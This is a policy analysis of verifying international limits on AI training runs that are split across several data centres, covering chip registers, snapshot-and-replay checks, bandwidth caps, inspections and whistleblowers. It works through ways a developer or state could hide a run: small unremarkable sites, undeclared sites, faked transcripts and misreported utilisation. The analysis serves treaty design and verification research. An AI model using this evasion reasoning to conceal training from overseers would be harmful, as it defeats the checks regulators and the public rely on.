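One rack of Nvidia's GB200 system holds 72 B200 chips, equivalent to about 180 H100s. Based on Epoch AI's overhead factor, the rack needs about 150 kilowatts. Three racks are equivalent to about 550 H100s and need about 450 kilowatts, just below the 500 kilowatts at which European data centres must report their energy performance.

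Outside observers have almost no chance of recognising a room like this. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the cooling equipment at 1 MW already resembles that of a supermarket or a mid-sized office. At 100 H100-equivalents, the installation fits into a 12-metre shipping container and needs only packaged air conditioners, the kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity.

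Ansari writes that large training runs have distinctive, sustained power profiles and gives the example of BLOOM, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, the same as one GB200 rack. Someone reading the building's meter might find the profile distinctive, but it would be hard to pick out from millions of utility accounts.

Using such small rooms would also be difficult for the developer. The Grok 4-sized run would need about 180 of them, or about 630 if Epoch AI's rule for the extra computing that low-communication training needs still holds with so many sites. The three racks in each room have only about 40 terabytes of chip memory, about a third of what one copy of the model needs during training. Like small cloud rentals, such rooms are better suited to generating reinforcement learning traces.

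If a few racks generate traces for a larger run, outside observers would do better to search for the site that does the training steps, provided it is large enough to find. Searching for the rooms that hold those racks isn't worth the effort.

### Whether split runs remain trackable

Heim and Pilz told Transformer in 2025 that fears that split runs would be hard to track were overstated. They argued that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even across several locations, and that governments could follow these companies' chip purchases. Each data centre would still be too big to keep secret. Even if a developer made every site small enough to escape notice, connecting the sites would require conspicuous fibre construction.

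This is convincing for the runs the article is about. It begins with a forecast that frontier training will need five gigawatts by 2030. If ten sites shared that load, each would need 500 MW, comparable to some of the largest data centres in Epoch AI's directory today. A developer using 16 MW sites would need more than 300 of them.

The argument about size is weaker for a run of 80 or 160 MW, and the argument about fibre has weakened more over time. The developer in the ten-site example could rent fibre in existing cables, or use ordinary data-centre connections if the sites synchronise rarely. Transformer did warn that reinforcement learning might remove the need for both large facilities and large fibre projects.

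Cost remains an obstacle whatever the size of the sites. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 16 MW site costs about $600 million and ten cost about $6 billion. Few organisations can spend that much, which supports Heim and Pilz's emphasis on watching owners. Cost is less of an obstacle for governments, which can afford these sums and can keep their spending secret.

Epoch AI considers computing easy to track in a few massive data centres, or in many "smaller (but still large)" ones joined by dedicated fibre. It expects regulators to struggle if thousands of computers can train a frontier model over the internet. Ten mid-sized sites using Decoupled DiLoCo fit neither case, because they have one wealthy owner, as the large data centres do, but may not need dedicated fibre to connect them.

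Ansari considers distributed training one of the main threats to compute governance and expects sites to become harder to identify. He adds that software for recognising AI workloads becomes less accurate when a run is spread across several providers. His concern is well founded for mid-sized sites, although nobody has measured how quickly they are becoming harder to identify. Observers have, however, become better at tracking the largest campuses. Epoch AI's directory now includes sites on several continents, and its analysts can often tell when a building opened to within a few weeks.

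## Verifying a treaty at declared sites

Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what its chips are calculating. A treaty could help by requiring states to declare their AI data centres and admit inspectors. The verifier, which might be an international agency or another government, then has to establish that the declarations are correct, meaning the declared chips did what the state says they did, and complete, meaning no undeclared chips took part. Checking completeness requires a search for unknown sites, whereas inspectors can check correctness at sites they already know.

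*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes several ways to cheat with declared chips. A developer might misreport its work, report only some of it, or report it honestly and hope nobody notices that the work breaks a rule. The report points out that a rational cheat will choose whichever method the verifier checks least well, so one weak check can make several strong ones ineffective.

### Sampling chips and replaying their training

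Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that later work draws on. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, the firmware (software built into each chip) copies the fragment of the model in the chip's memory and records a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals.
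3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of all declared chips, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For every hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to that fragment of the model. Inspectors rerun short segments of the training to see whether they get the same result.

The reruns take place on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides have secured and disconnected from the outside world. The developer initially hands over only hashes of its transcript. The data and the model never leave the cluster.

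The number of chips to inspect depends on the run's share of all declared chips:

chips to inspect = ln(1 − chance of detection) ÷ ln(1 − run's share of chips × chance that a chip holds a useful snapshot)

If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in a run will have recorded at least one after a month. Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, proposed in 2025. The Grok 4-sized example run would pass this limit in its first five hours, so nearly every snapshot would be evidence of a violation. The run uses 97,500 H100s. If the declared stock were a million H100s, inspecting 24 at random would give a 90% chance of finding one with a snapshot from the run. With a stock of 20 million, inspectors would need to check about 500 for the same chance.

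Those numbers are the same whether the chips are in one building or ten. Shavit says the scheme applies to clusters split across several data centres or cloud providers, provided each uses specialised AI chips. If several owners each contribute a few chips, he suggests sampling all owners' chips as if they belonged to one owner. He estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 FLOP, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. By the same arithmetic, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about ten times as many inspectors.

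The scheme's sampling is strong, but its replay is weaker. Researchers have already found ways to fake transcripts that pass the original replay test, and Shavit leaves a secure version as an open problem. The defences he suggests include requiring every run to start from random numbers produced by a known generator, so that a developer can't present one long run as several short ones. The verifier can also keep some tests secret, because the developer has to commit to a transcript before knowing how inspectors will examine it.

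### Schemes designed with split runs in mind

Later proposals give more attention to distributed training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. It counts chips in different places as one cluster if a single entity controls them. It therefore covers training across several campuses, but not training on chips pooled over the internet with no controlling entity.

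The report proposes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Splitting a training run across sites affects the layers differently.

| Layer | How it works | What changes when a run is split |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | chips sign certificates stating which code, data and model they used | certificates from all sites have to link up |
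| Network taps | devices record a sample of the data passing between chips | links between sites need taps too |
| Analogue sensors | power use and similar readings show whether chips did more than declared | waiting for other sites can look like spare capacity |
| Whistleblower programmes | staff report violations confidentially | every host state has to protect them |
| Interviews | inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | staff at different sites can contradict one another |
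| National intelligence | states use their own agents and surveillance | there are more places to watch |

The three layers that rely on people need no new technology, but their reliability is uncertain. OpenAI listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret violation on that scale would require many people to keep quiet. But a government could use a smaller, carefully vetted team, and automation may reduce the number further.

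Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across many data centres will lose very little efficiency, so their scheme has to cover small sites as well as large ones. It calls for special verification hardware in data centres and a mutually verified data centre that would analyse the results without exposing secrets. They conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. This forecast is encouraging because it would hold even if distributed training were efficient, provided states do the work.

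*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, considers how a verifier might exclude some data centres from close monitoring. Excluding centres just because each has too few chips for a large run would be unsafe, since a developer could split the run across several of them, as in the report's example of 20 centres with 5,000 H100s each. Under what the report calls compute accounting, each site would keep a register of what its chips did and show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

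### Joining the records of ten sites

When all training takes place at one site, inspectors can trace how the model developed from a single transcript. When a run is split across sites, each site's records cover only part of that process, so inspectors have to combine them in a way that depends on the training method.

With standard data parallelism, all copies of the model stay identical, so one transcript can describe the whole run. But rerunning even a single batch requires data from all ten sites. With DiLoCo, inspectors can rerun one site's work between exchanges using only that site's data, but they then have to check how the developer combined the copies.

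Suppose the ten sites in the example exchange updates every 500 batches. Each round lasts about two hours, and the run has 1,152 rounds. Extending Shavit's approach to this run would take four checks:

1. At the start of a round, each site lodges a hash of the shared model with the verifier. All ten hashes should match.
2. At the end of the round, each site lodges a hash of the update it is about to send.
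3. Inspectors choose a site and a round at random and rerun the local training. The result should match the update that the site sent, within a small tolerance, because AI chips don't repeat a calculation exactly.
4. Inspectors combine the ten updates themselves and confirm that the result is the shared model with which the next round began.

Without the second and fourth checks, the model would contain the results of computation not accounted for in any local log. In each round, a site receives the combined work of nine others, about 4×10^23 FLOP, as an update of a few terabytes. The update's size depends on the number of parameters and the compression, not on how much computing produced it. An inspector who measures only the traffic therefore can't tell whether nine sites contributed or nineteen.

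If an undeclared eleventh site sent its own update, the fourth check would fail. If the developer mixed that update into the one from a declared site, the third check should fail whenever inspectors reran that site's work. If the developer did this through one declared site in every round, a tenth of all the site records would be false, and rerunning 22 records chosen at random would give a 90% chance of including at least one false record. On a trusted cluster of 1,400 H100s, about the minimum needed to hold one copy of the model, each rerun would take about 15 hours and all 22 about 13 days.

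Inspectors may not recognise a false record even if their sample includes it. Small numerical differences accumulate over 500 batches, so the tolerance can't be very tight. It appears that no one has tested whether an eleventh site's contribution would stand out in a model this large. A developer could also claim that a declared site had trained two copies of the model, when one really came from elsewhere. Reruns of both copies would succeed, so inspectors would have to show that the site didn't have enough computing capacity to train both.

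Storage adds to the cost. At 4 bits per parameter, the updates from all ten sites would total about 41 petabytes over the run. The developer could save space by keeping only hashes and recreating an update when inspectors ask for it, but it would then have to keep the data and a saved model to start from.

Decoupled DiLoCo lets sites fall out of step, so updates can arrive late, be weighted differently, or be missing. This makes the records harder to join. The verifier needs a log of which updates the developer used, in what order and with what weight. The central "syncer" has this information, but it runs on ordinary processors, so a treaty that required only AI chips to keep records would not cover it.

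**Reinforcement learning.** Snapshots could help identify sites that generate traces for reinforcement learning. A site serving customers may keep the same model for weeks, but a site producing traces receives a new version every few training updates. Inspectors who found a series of slightly different versions would have reason to ask where the updates came from. Snapshots wouldn't help identify sites that generate synthetic data, because those sites can use one unchanged model for months.

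### Inspectors in several states

Inspectors need access to every declared site in a split run, but they don't always have to arrive at the same time. If all sites submit hashes during the run, the developer can't safely rewrite the records at one site after learning what inspectors found at another. Serial numbers built into the chips prevent the developer from moving servers between sites so that inspectors count them twice. Shavit also suggests that owners could send selected chips to a neutral place for inspection, which would reduce travel and the need to let inspectors into sensitive buildings.

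Without such records, simultaneous visits matter much more. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia as a precedent for inspections at short notice. Its figure of 18 inspections a year comes from *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024). At that rate, visiting each of ten sites once would use more than half of a year's inspections on one training run.

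If the sites are in several countries, every host government has to allow the inspections. Suppose three of the ten are in states outside the treaty. Those sites would contribute 1.5×10^26 FLOP that the inspectors would have no right to examine. A treaty could prohibit declared sites from accepting updates from places that inspectors can't visit. This would severely restrict international companies, but it would give inspectors a clear violation to look for.

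The trusted cluster also becomes harder to set up. Shavit's version has to satisfy one developer and one verifier, while a run in five countries might need a cluster that five governments trust with their companies' models and data. Alternatively, each country could have its own trusted cluster, and the clusters would exchange only hashes and test results. DiLoCo would suit this arrangement better than standard data parallelism, since inspectors can rerun each site's work separately.

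Inspectors may also find a violation without knowing who is responsible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to detect. A failure to report would then suggest complicity. But that inference is less fair when a training run is split across sites, because a host government might have accurate records of its own site and no way of knowing about the others.

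### Adding up the computation

The verifier can check a declared total by calculating the computation at each site and adding the results:

FLOP at one site = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation (the share of peak achieved)

Each of the ten sites has 9,750 H100s, which provide 23.4 million chip-hours in 100 days. With 8-bit training at 30% utilisation, each site performs

23.4 million × 3,600 × 1.979×10^15 × 0.30 ≈ 5.0×10^25 FLOP.

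Ten sites therefore perform 5.0×10^26 FLOP, which matches the declaration. Inspectors can count the chips, check the hours against power records and, if they know the numerical precision, look up the peak rate. Shavit's calculations use about 10^15 FLOP/s for an H100, which is its 16-bit rate. An inspector who applied that figure to this 8-bit run would account for only half of the computation.

Utilisation is much harder to establish. An error of one percentage point at all ten sites changes the estimated total by 1.7×10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for an entire model.

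| True utilisation | Total for ten sites | Difference from the declared total |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 4.5×10^26 FLOP | −5.0×10^25 |
| 29% | 4.8×10^26 FLOP | −1.7×10^25 |
| 30% | 5.0×10^26 FLOP | none |
| 31% | 5.2×10^26 FLOP | +1.7×10^25 |
| 33% | 5.5×10^26 FLOP | +5.0×10^25 |

If inspectors can't tell 30% utilisation from 33%, the developer could attribute an eleventh site's work to the ten declared ones. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP by this method, inspectors would have to know the average utilisation to within 0.06 percentage points.

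If the errors at ten sites are independent, an error of about three points at each site would average out to about one point across the run. But inspectors will probably use the same sensors and the same model of the workload everywhere. If that method is wrong by three points at one site, it's likely to be wrong in the same direction at the others.

Split training also gives the developer an innocent explanation when a declared job takes longer than it should, which is one sign of hidden work. At a single site, inspectors can compare the job with a similar one on the same hardware, but a developer training across ten sites can say that the chips were waiting for an update. If it claimed to lose 5% of the time to waiting and really lost 1%, the difference would allow about 2×10^25 FLOP of other work. Inspectors would have to compare the network records at both ends of each link to test the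 claim.

Rules that ignore small amounts of unexplained computing at each site can also allow a large total across sites. If each site may leave 10^24 FLOP unexplained, ten sites may leave 10^25. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that small violations can combine into a large one and suggests stricter limits for the individual checks. For a training run split across sites, a single allowance for everything a developer controls would be simpler.

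More sensors would reduce the error but would be expensive. According to the report, precise accounting may require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which would mean 97,500 devices for the example run and millions worldwide. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Adding up computation is therefore a useful test for large omissions, but a verifier enforcing a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP would also need snapshots and reruns.

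### Limits on bandwidth between sites

A treaty could also limit how much data flows in and out of a group of chips. *Mechanisms* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would have enough capacity for users' questions and the model's answers, but not for the gradients that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but wouldn't have to see any code. MIRI's researchers consider this one of the more promising methods and think it needs only minor changes to existing technology.

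Low-communication training largely defeats such a limit if it applies to a whole site. If each of a site's 9,750 H100s generates 1,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes per token, the site sends 0.3 Gbit/s of text.

| Activity at one site | Outside bandwidth |
|---|---|
| Standard data parallelism | about 160,000 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo, 4-bit updates spread over 500 batches | about 4 Gbit/s |
| Writing text for users | about 0.3 Gbit/s |
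| DiLoCo with the compression used for Covenant-72B | about 0.1 to 0.2 Gbit/s |

A limit of 1 Gbit/s would stop standard data parallelism and hinder the 4-bit version of DiLoCo, but it might not stop the most compressed version. Rahman reports that Covenant-72B, the pooled model still in training in December 2025, has since appeared and that its developers compressed updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. The model in the example is a hundred times larger, so the last row shows something that might be possible but that no one has done.

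The limit is much more effective around small groups of chips. A group of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes of memory. Training one copy of the example model takes about 115 terabytes, so at least a dozen groups would have to share each copy and constantly exchange intermediate results. DiLoCo doesn't reduce this traffic, and compressing it may harm the model.

The developer could instead train a smaller model, of up to about 640 billion parameters, with one copy in each group. The example's hardware would then hold about 760 copies. If Epoch AI's rule for the cost of low-communication training held for so many copies, the run would need three to four times as much computation as on a single cluster. A bandwidth limit would therefore make a violation slower and more expensive, and give inspectors more time to find it.

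A tight limit would also hinder reinforcement learning. If a group of 128 chips could receive data only as fast as it writes text, about 4 megabits per second, loading a new copy of the example model would take more than five months, so the operator would have to load models under supervision. Generating traces with a frequently updated model would be impractical unless the developer could compress the updates enormously. The limit wouldn't affect synthetic data generation, which needs only one copy of the model.

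Rahman advises against bandwidth caps, which he rates as effective against private groups but weak against states. However, his assessment is of caps on internet connections, which would affect ordinary households and be easy for a state to evade. Limits inside declared data centres are more practical because inspectors can examine the cables. They would work best for sorting sites. A data centre that only serves models could accept the limit and avoid most other checks, while one that trains models would keep its fast connections and provide full records.

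A related proposal, the "fixed set", would build the limit into chips by allowing fast communication only within a group that the authorities had approved. Rahman says this would block the communication that DiLoCo depends on. It would do so only if the limit on communication outside the group were very low.

### Stopping a split run

If inspectors discover a violation, closing one site may not stop it. With standard data parallelism, losing a site interrupts training until the developer reorganises the remaining ones, but Decoupled DiLoCo can continue without interruption. If the example run lost one of its ten sites halfway through, the other nine would need about 56 more days to finish instead of 50. If it lost five, the other five would need 100.

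Seizing the hardware at one site wouldn't remove the model, because every site has a complete copy. Closing the syncer would stop the exchange of updates, but the developer could move that job to other ordinary computers. Rahman therefore recommends coordinating inspections across a suspected network. For declared sites, a treaty could specify in advance that an order to stop applies to the run and everyone taking part in it, wherever they are.

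Kryś and colleagues call the difficulty of shutting down such systems the "no off-switch" problem. It is more serious for decentralised training than for multi-campus training, because a company that coordinates ten sites can stop them all if its government orders it to, while there may be nobody who can stop an internet pool.

Chips could also be designed to stop working when their licences expire, a proposal called offline licensing. The authorities could then stop a run at any number of sites by refusing to renew the licences, but the chips would keep working until their current licences expired. If all chips in the example had just received 30-day licences, they could perform another 1.5×10^26 FLOP before stopping, compared with 5×10^24 FLOP with one-day licences.

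Frequent renewal would give whoever issues the licences enormous power over other countries' data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would reduce the risk of abuse but could delay an urgent stop. It also describes a weaker version in which a state issues its own licences and the verifier only observes. Governments might accept this more readily, but it couldn't stop a run that the state supported.

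Inspectors would then have to make sure nobody resumed the run from a saved copy. Shavit's rule about random starting numbers would help, because a developer that restarted training elsewhere would have to explain where the partly trained model came from, and an accurate transcript would lead back to the prohibited run.

### What is ready in 2026

Ansari rated 20 hardware-based mechanisms in April 2026 and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count chips and install cameras as soon as states agreed to let them in. Most of the more detailed checks on computation need further development.

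| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Physical inspections and cameras | usable now, with access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | usable now, reliability uncertain |
| Cloud billing and chip-hour records | in commercial use, but separate for each provider |
| Counters in H100s that record operations | exist, but offer little protection against tampering |
| Confidential Computing, which runs approved tests on secret data | available, probably not secure against states |
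| Rerunning parts of training | research methods exist, with known ways to cheat |
| Bandwidth limits around groups of chips | designed, using mostly existing technology |
| Network taps and sensors for verification | need development and large-scale production |
| Tamper-resistant metering built into chips | needs research |
| Trusted clusters for rival states | proposed |

*Mechanisms* estimates that engineers could design and test one of the missing components, a kind of secure monitoring processor, in under two years and then attach it to existing chips. Ansari argues that such devices don't have to be impossible to break into. As with IAEA equipment, it may be enough for inspectors to see that somebody has tampered with them. This standard is more realistic, but it requires repeated visits, and a training run spread across ten sites gives inspectors more places to check.

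In the United States, political demand is currently mainly for tools to enforce export controls, such as the chip tracking in the Chip Security Act. Rahman reports that the Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports. He recommends offering similar rewards for reporting unauthorised training runs.

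## Finding undeclared sites that add up to a large run

Inspectors can't take snapshots from chips they don't know about. To check that a state's declarations are complete, a verifier can count the world's AI chips and try to locate any that are unaccounted for, or look for undeclared sites directly.

Searching for undeclared sites is more useful when owners have a duty to register AI hardware. Outside observers can rarely tell which run a site is working on. But if a treaty requires owners to register every cluster above a certain size, inspectors who find an unregistered one have found a violation, whatever it is being used for.

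### How many chips could go missing

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million.

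The Grok 4-sized example run needs 97,500 H100-equivalents for 8-bit training or 195,000 for 16-bit training.

| World stock, in H100-equivalents | Share needed, 8-bit | Share needed, 16-bit | Hardware missed by a 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million (running, end of 2025) | 0.6% | 1.2% | 160,000 |
| 20 million (sold, end of 2025) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 200,000 |
| 60 million (end of 2026, if growth continues) | 0.16% | 0.33% | 600,000 |

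A register that missed 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 could leave out enough hardware for two such runs at 8-bit precision. At the end of 2026, the same error would leave out enough for six. The register would have to be more complete still to rule out a run that lasts a year instead of 100 days, which needs only about 27,000 H100s. If a treaty set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, about 53 H100s could reach it in a year, which is fewer than three of every million chips sold by the end of 2025.

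Smaller sites are harder to see, but splitting the run makes it slightly easier to detect by counting chips on a register that covers every location, because low-communication training needs extra computing. A developer using ten sites would have to keep about 153,000 H100s off the register to finish in 100 days, based on Epoch AI's rule for that extra computing.

Public estimates are far too rough for this purpose. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two, and the database leaves out smaller chipmakers and doesn't subtract retired chips. Estimates for single developers are also too rough. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, between 551,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even this range, the narrowest for the five developers covered, is wider than the size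 of the example run, and the range for OpenAI is more than nine times the size of the run.

A register could quickly cover most of the world's AI compute, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The other 29% would be harder to cover, and it comes to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for some 60 runs of the example's size.

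### Tracking chips from the factory

The most detailed proposal for a register comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. It uses three kinds of record:

- Production records. Monitoring starts when factories make the memory and logic chips and continues through packaging and assembly until the finished chips are in a declared site. A factory that inspectors can't monitor has to stop making AI chips.
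- Registers. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state lists the location, type, number and connections of the chips in its clusters, with serial numbers where they exist. It updates the list at least every 90 days.
- Transfer reports. A state gives 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, at home or abroad. The treaty's technical body has to approve the move, and inspectors may watch it.

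Broken chips stay on the books until the technical body has certified their destruction. The verifier can then calculate:

missing chips = chips produced − chips destroyed under supervision − chips found at declared sites

Comparing serial numbers is better than comparing totals, because two errors can cancel and leave a total that looks right. A missing serial number also gives investigators a production batch and a first buyer to ask about.

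The records also have to be updated quickly. In the 90 days between register updates, 97,500 H100s could complete nine-tenths of the example run, so the verifier would depend on transfer reports to notice chips leaving a declared site. If the stock grows from 20 to 60 million H100-equivalents in 2026, factories will add an average of 110,000 a day, so a single day's production would exceed the number of chips needed for the example run.

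This kind of monitoring is feasible for new chips because so few companies can make them, although Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Chips already sold are harder to monitor. If only new production were monitored, untracked chips would make up a smaller share of the world's total each year, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from their absolute number. They think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The low end of that range would be enough for the example run.

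Under this proposal, governments would collect several years of sales records for these older chips from chip designers, distributors and server makers. Foreign inspectors could check samples of these records rather than all of them. Governments would also watch the repair trade and the black market, and pay owners who hand chips over. A factory record shows that a smuggled chip exists, but the sales records may end at a reseller that has since closed.

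### A register that starts at 16 chips

Scher and colleagues would require registration of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 was more than 3,000 times higher. Under their definition, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, their servers exchange more than 25 Gbit/s, or they "are networked to perform workloads together". The last condition has no minimum speed, so ten distant sites sharing a run would count as one cluster even if they used low-communication training.

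They chose 16 H100s partly to fit their training thresholds. At 50% of their 8-bit peak, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which the treaty would require approval for a run, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, above which it would ban the run. At the 30% used in the example, reaching 10^24 takes more than three years. They also chose this number because very few individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

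Faster chips weaken the second reason. One B200 equals about 2.5 H100s, so a single server with eight B200s is over the limit. Few hobbyists have such a machine, but a university department or a small company might.

Under the treaty, owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into shared, monitored facilities, where they could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this overly onerous, because cloud customers already work this way. That is reasonable for a start-up that rents most of its computing, but less so for a hospital that keeps patient data in its own building or a factory whose machines need an answer within milliseconds. Anyone training a model above 10^22 FLOP would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. The treaty allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles,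 and governments could offer owners compensation or subsidised electricity.

The limit might have to fall further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues consider monitoring those undesirable even if it were possible. This is one reason their treaty also restricts research, including research on distributed training that would allow development outside monitored sites. These restrictions could slow the development of new methods but wouldn't remove DiLoCo, which is already published.

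Enforcement gets harder as clusters get smaller. Scher and colleagues rate how useful different evidence would be to a foreign verifier:

| Evidence | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful |
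| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | somewhat useful | not useful | not useful |
| Electricity use | very useful | not useful | not useful | not useful |

Nobody has tested these judgements in a real search. But the order is plausible, because a small site may look like any other building, but its chips still came from a factory and somebody had to install them. The ten sites in the example, with 9,750 H100s each, fall just below the first column.

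The draft also sets inconsistent deadlines. Its main text gives states 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, while an appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. The appendix seems more realistic. It would start with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and reach those above 1,000 by the tenth day. By then it would have covered all ten sites in the example, if their owner reported them.

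### Sites too small to register

Rahman, also at MIRI, finds in simulations that sites smaller than every proposed registration threshold could together exceed existing training thresholds, though less efficiently. This would still be illegal under Scher and colleagues' definition because the sites would be working together, but no single site would look suspicious enough to reveal it.

Rahman fitted the simulation's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. He calls the general finding robust but warns that the numbers are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. "Robust" seems fair for the lowest thresholds, which need the least extrapolation, but the result at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is closer to an informed guess.

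Rahman's first remedy is to limit the total memory, as well as the total speed, of the AI chips a site can have without registering. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could hold a large model and stay below a limit that counts only operations per second. Rahman proposes a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. To stay below it, a developer would have to train a smaller model at each site, which wastes computing in a very long run, or divide the model between sites, which requires far more communication.

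He estimates that the developer would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model and would pay about 50% more for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Both figures come from the same simulation and share its uncertainty. The memory limit would add little to the burden on ordinary owners. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which is below the limit. One with eight B200s exceeds it with about 1,500 gigabytes, but that server is already over the limit on speed. Scher and colleagues' definition of a cluster now includes the memory limit, although their appendix on finding chips still describes the older version.

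**A register with location checks.** Rahman also recommends combining a chip registry, which records who owns each chip, with location verification. If thousands of chips stopped replying to location checks at once, the authorities would know that something was wrong even if they hadn't found any site. Most older chips can't take part in these checks, so the authorities would still have to track older chips through paper records.

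### Staff, contracts and purchases

A developer with many small sites needs more people than one with a single large site, because each site needs someone to install and repair the servers and deal with the landlord and the electricity company. Rahman argues that all these people are potential witnesses, so measures that force a developer to use more sites also make whistleblower programmes more effective.

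Suppose everyone who knows that a site is unregistered has a 1% chance of reporting it during the run, and they decide independently. With 50 such people, the chance of at least one report is about 39%. With 200, it is about 87%. But a developer that chooses loyal staff lowers everyone's chance of reporting. If each person's chance is 0.1%, the chance of at least one report from 200 people is only 18%.

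A register also reduces what a witness has to know. An electrician may not know what the chips are training or that nine other sites exist, but can still report an address and a rough number of servers. The verifier can then check whether the site is on the register. Without a registration rule, the same tip would describe an ordinary data centre.

People will report only if it is reasonably safe. Scher and colleagues would ban retaliation, make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against such reports, and offer asylum and safe travel to witnesses and their families. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no comparable protection for people who report their own government. Scher and colleagues are less sure about paying witnesses, because a state may see rewards as bribing its citizens to defect.

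Rahman favours rewards modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays people who report financial misconduct 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty and has recovered billions of dollars. Congress is considering similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports in the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026, and the Senate passed its bill by unanimous consent on 20 May, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate's bill was still pending in the House on 11 June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026).

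As introduced, the House version offers 10 to 30% of any fine above $1 million that the government collects, and people who aren't US citizens can qualify, according to policyrisk.com's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The reward could attract tips about smugglers from the countries where they operate. It would do less to uncover secret training, even if Congress extended it to unauthorised runs as Rahman suggests, because there may be no fine to share if the developer is a foreign government or an empty shell company. A treaty would need a fund that pays for good information whether or not anyone collects a penalty.

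Purchases leave evidence even if no insider comes forward. Ten sites of 8 MW would cost about $3 billion at Epoch AI's figure for average construction cost. Rahman considers such spending easy to detect when the buyer is a private company in a market economy, and suggests that authorities audit organisations they suspect of undisclosed purchases. Splitting the order between suppliers makes each invoice smaller but creates more of them. Payments can also connect sites that look unrelated, if the same account pays for servers in one town and cooling equipment in another.

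A developer hiding a large run needs more chips to finish it quickly, which leaves a larger gap in the register and more purchases to explain. Training more slowly with fewer chips gives staff and investigators longer to notice the run.

### Inspections at short notice

Tips and missing serial numbers only give a verifier places to look. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, a state with credible information can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. A day is too short to empty a hall of 9,750 chips unnoticed, but it may be enough to empty a very small site.

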